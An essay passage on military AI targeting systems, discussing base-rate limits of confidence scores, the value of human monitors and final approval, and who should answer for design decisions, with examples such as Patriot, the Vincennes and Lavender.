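Estimating the chance that a van is dangerous is harder than setting the threshold. Suppose that one white van in 50 is dangerous, and that the suspicious cues are ten times as common among dangerous vans as among harmless ones. A van that shows them has only about a 17 per cent chance of being dangerous. For that chance to reach 80 per cent, the cues would have to be 196 times as common among dangerous vans. Designers can fix the threshold years ahead, but the share of dangerous vans and the meaning of the cues change from one town to the next, or when people start to flee. The meaning of the confidence scores changed in the same way when the imaginary unit moved to a new region.

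Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) write in *Integrators at War* that it is not necessarily possible to determine in advance how an AI system will function. They are concerned with decisions to go to war, where there are few past cases to learn from and it is nearly impossible to prove afterwards that the advice was wrong. Their objection applies less strongly to targeting, which offers more cases, but it still has some force. Patriot's designers wrote its criteria for anti-radiation missiles with weapons from all over the world in mind, and a descending Tornado jet met those criteria.

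Santoro partly allows for this by proposing to keep operators as monitors who watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of engagements. Such monitors could have noticed that a filter had begun to mark every displaced family. They would not have saved the Tornado, because a pattern takes several engagements to appear, and monitoring for long, quiet periods is the task Bainbridge thought people do worst.

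His claim about overrides also applies only to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", who he says cannot reliably correct it. Operators sometimes have more information or can get it. The captain of the Sides had his own radar picture, and a telephone call to a neighbourhood might reveal that families are still at home. Final approval is therefore worth keeping where the approver has a separate source of information and time to use it. It is worth little elsewhere, because an approver with only the system's screen and a few seconds delays the decision without adding much protection.

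The harder objection is about who answers for a bad design. Santoro replies that everyone along the chain should share responsibility, in varying degrees. An engineer who followed sound procedures would bear less than one who ignored a known fault, much as military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from recklessness. This is fair in principle, though he accepts that the military would have to extend its rules to these new roles. The record so far gives little reason to expect that. After the McCain collision, the Navy prosecuted the captain and a chief petty officer, but reporters found no consequences for anyone who had developed the controls. The inquiry into the Vincennes never mentioned the main contractor.

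Müller and colleagues say people tend to blame either "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators, who fit a system into an existing organisation and teach both sides about each other. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale data needed an integrator. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) similarly argues that commanders need more than reliable data and understandable software, and must learn to challenge the software as well as work with it.

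Holding people responsible for design decisions would require a separate record of who chose the threshold, what rate of wrongful attacks they expected, which tests failed, and who decided to field the system anyway. Officials would have to update it whenever somebody changed a setting in the field, as Lavender's users did, because those changes are also design decisions. In October 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners set deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the command gets authority over such settings, investigators will at least know to request its records.
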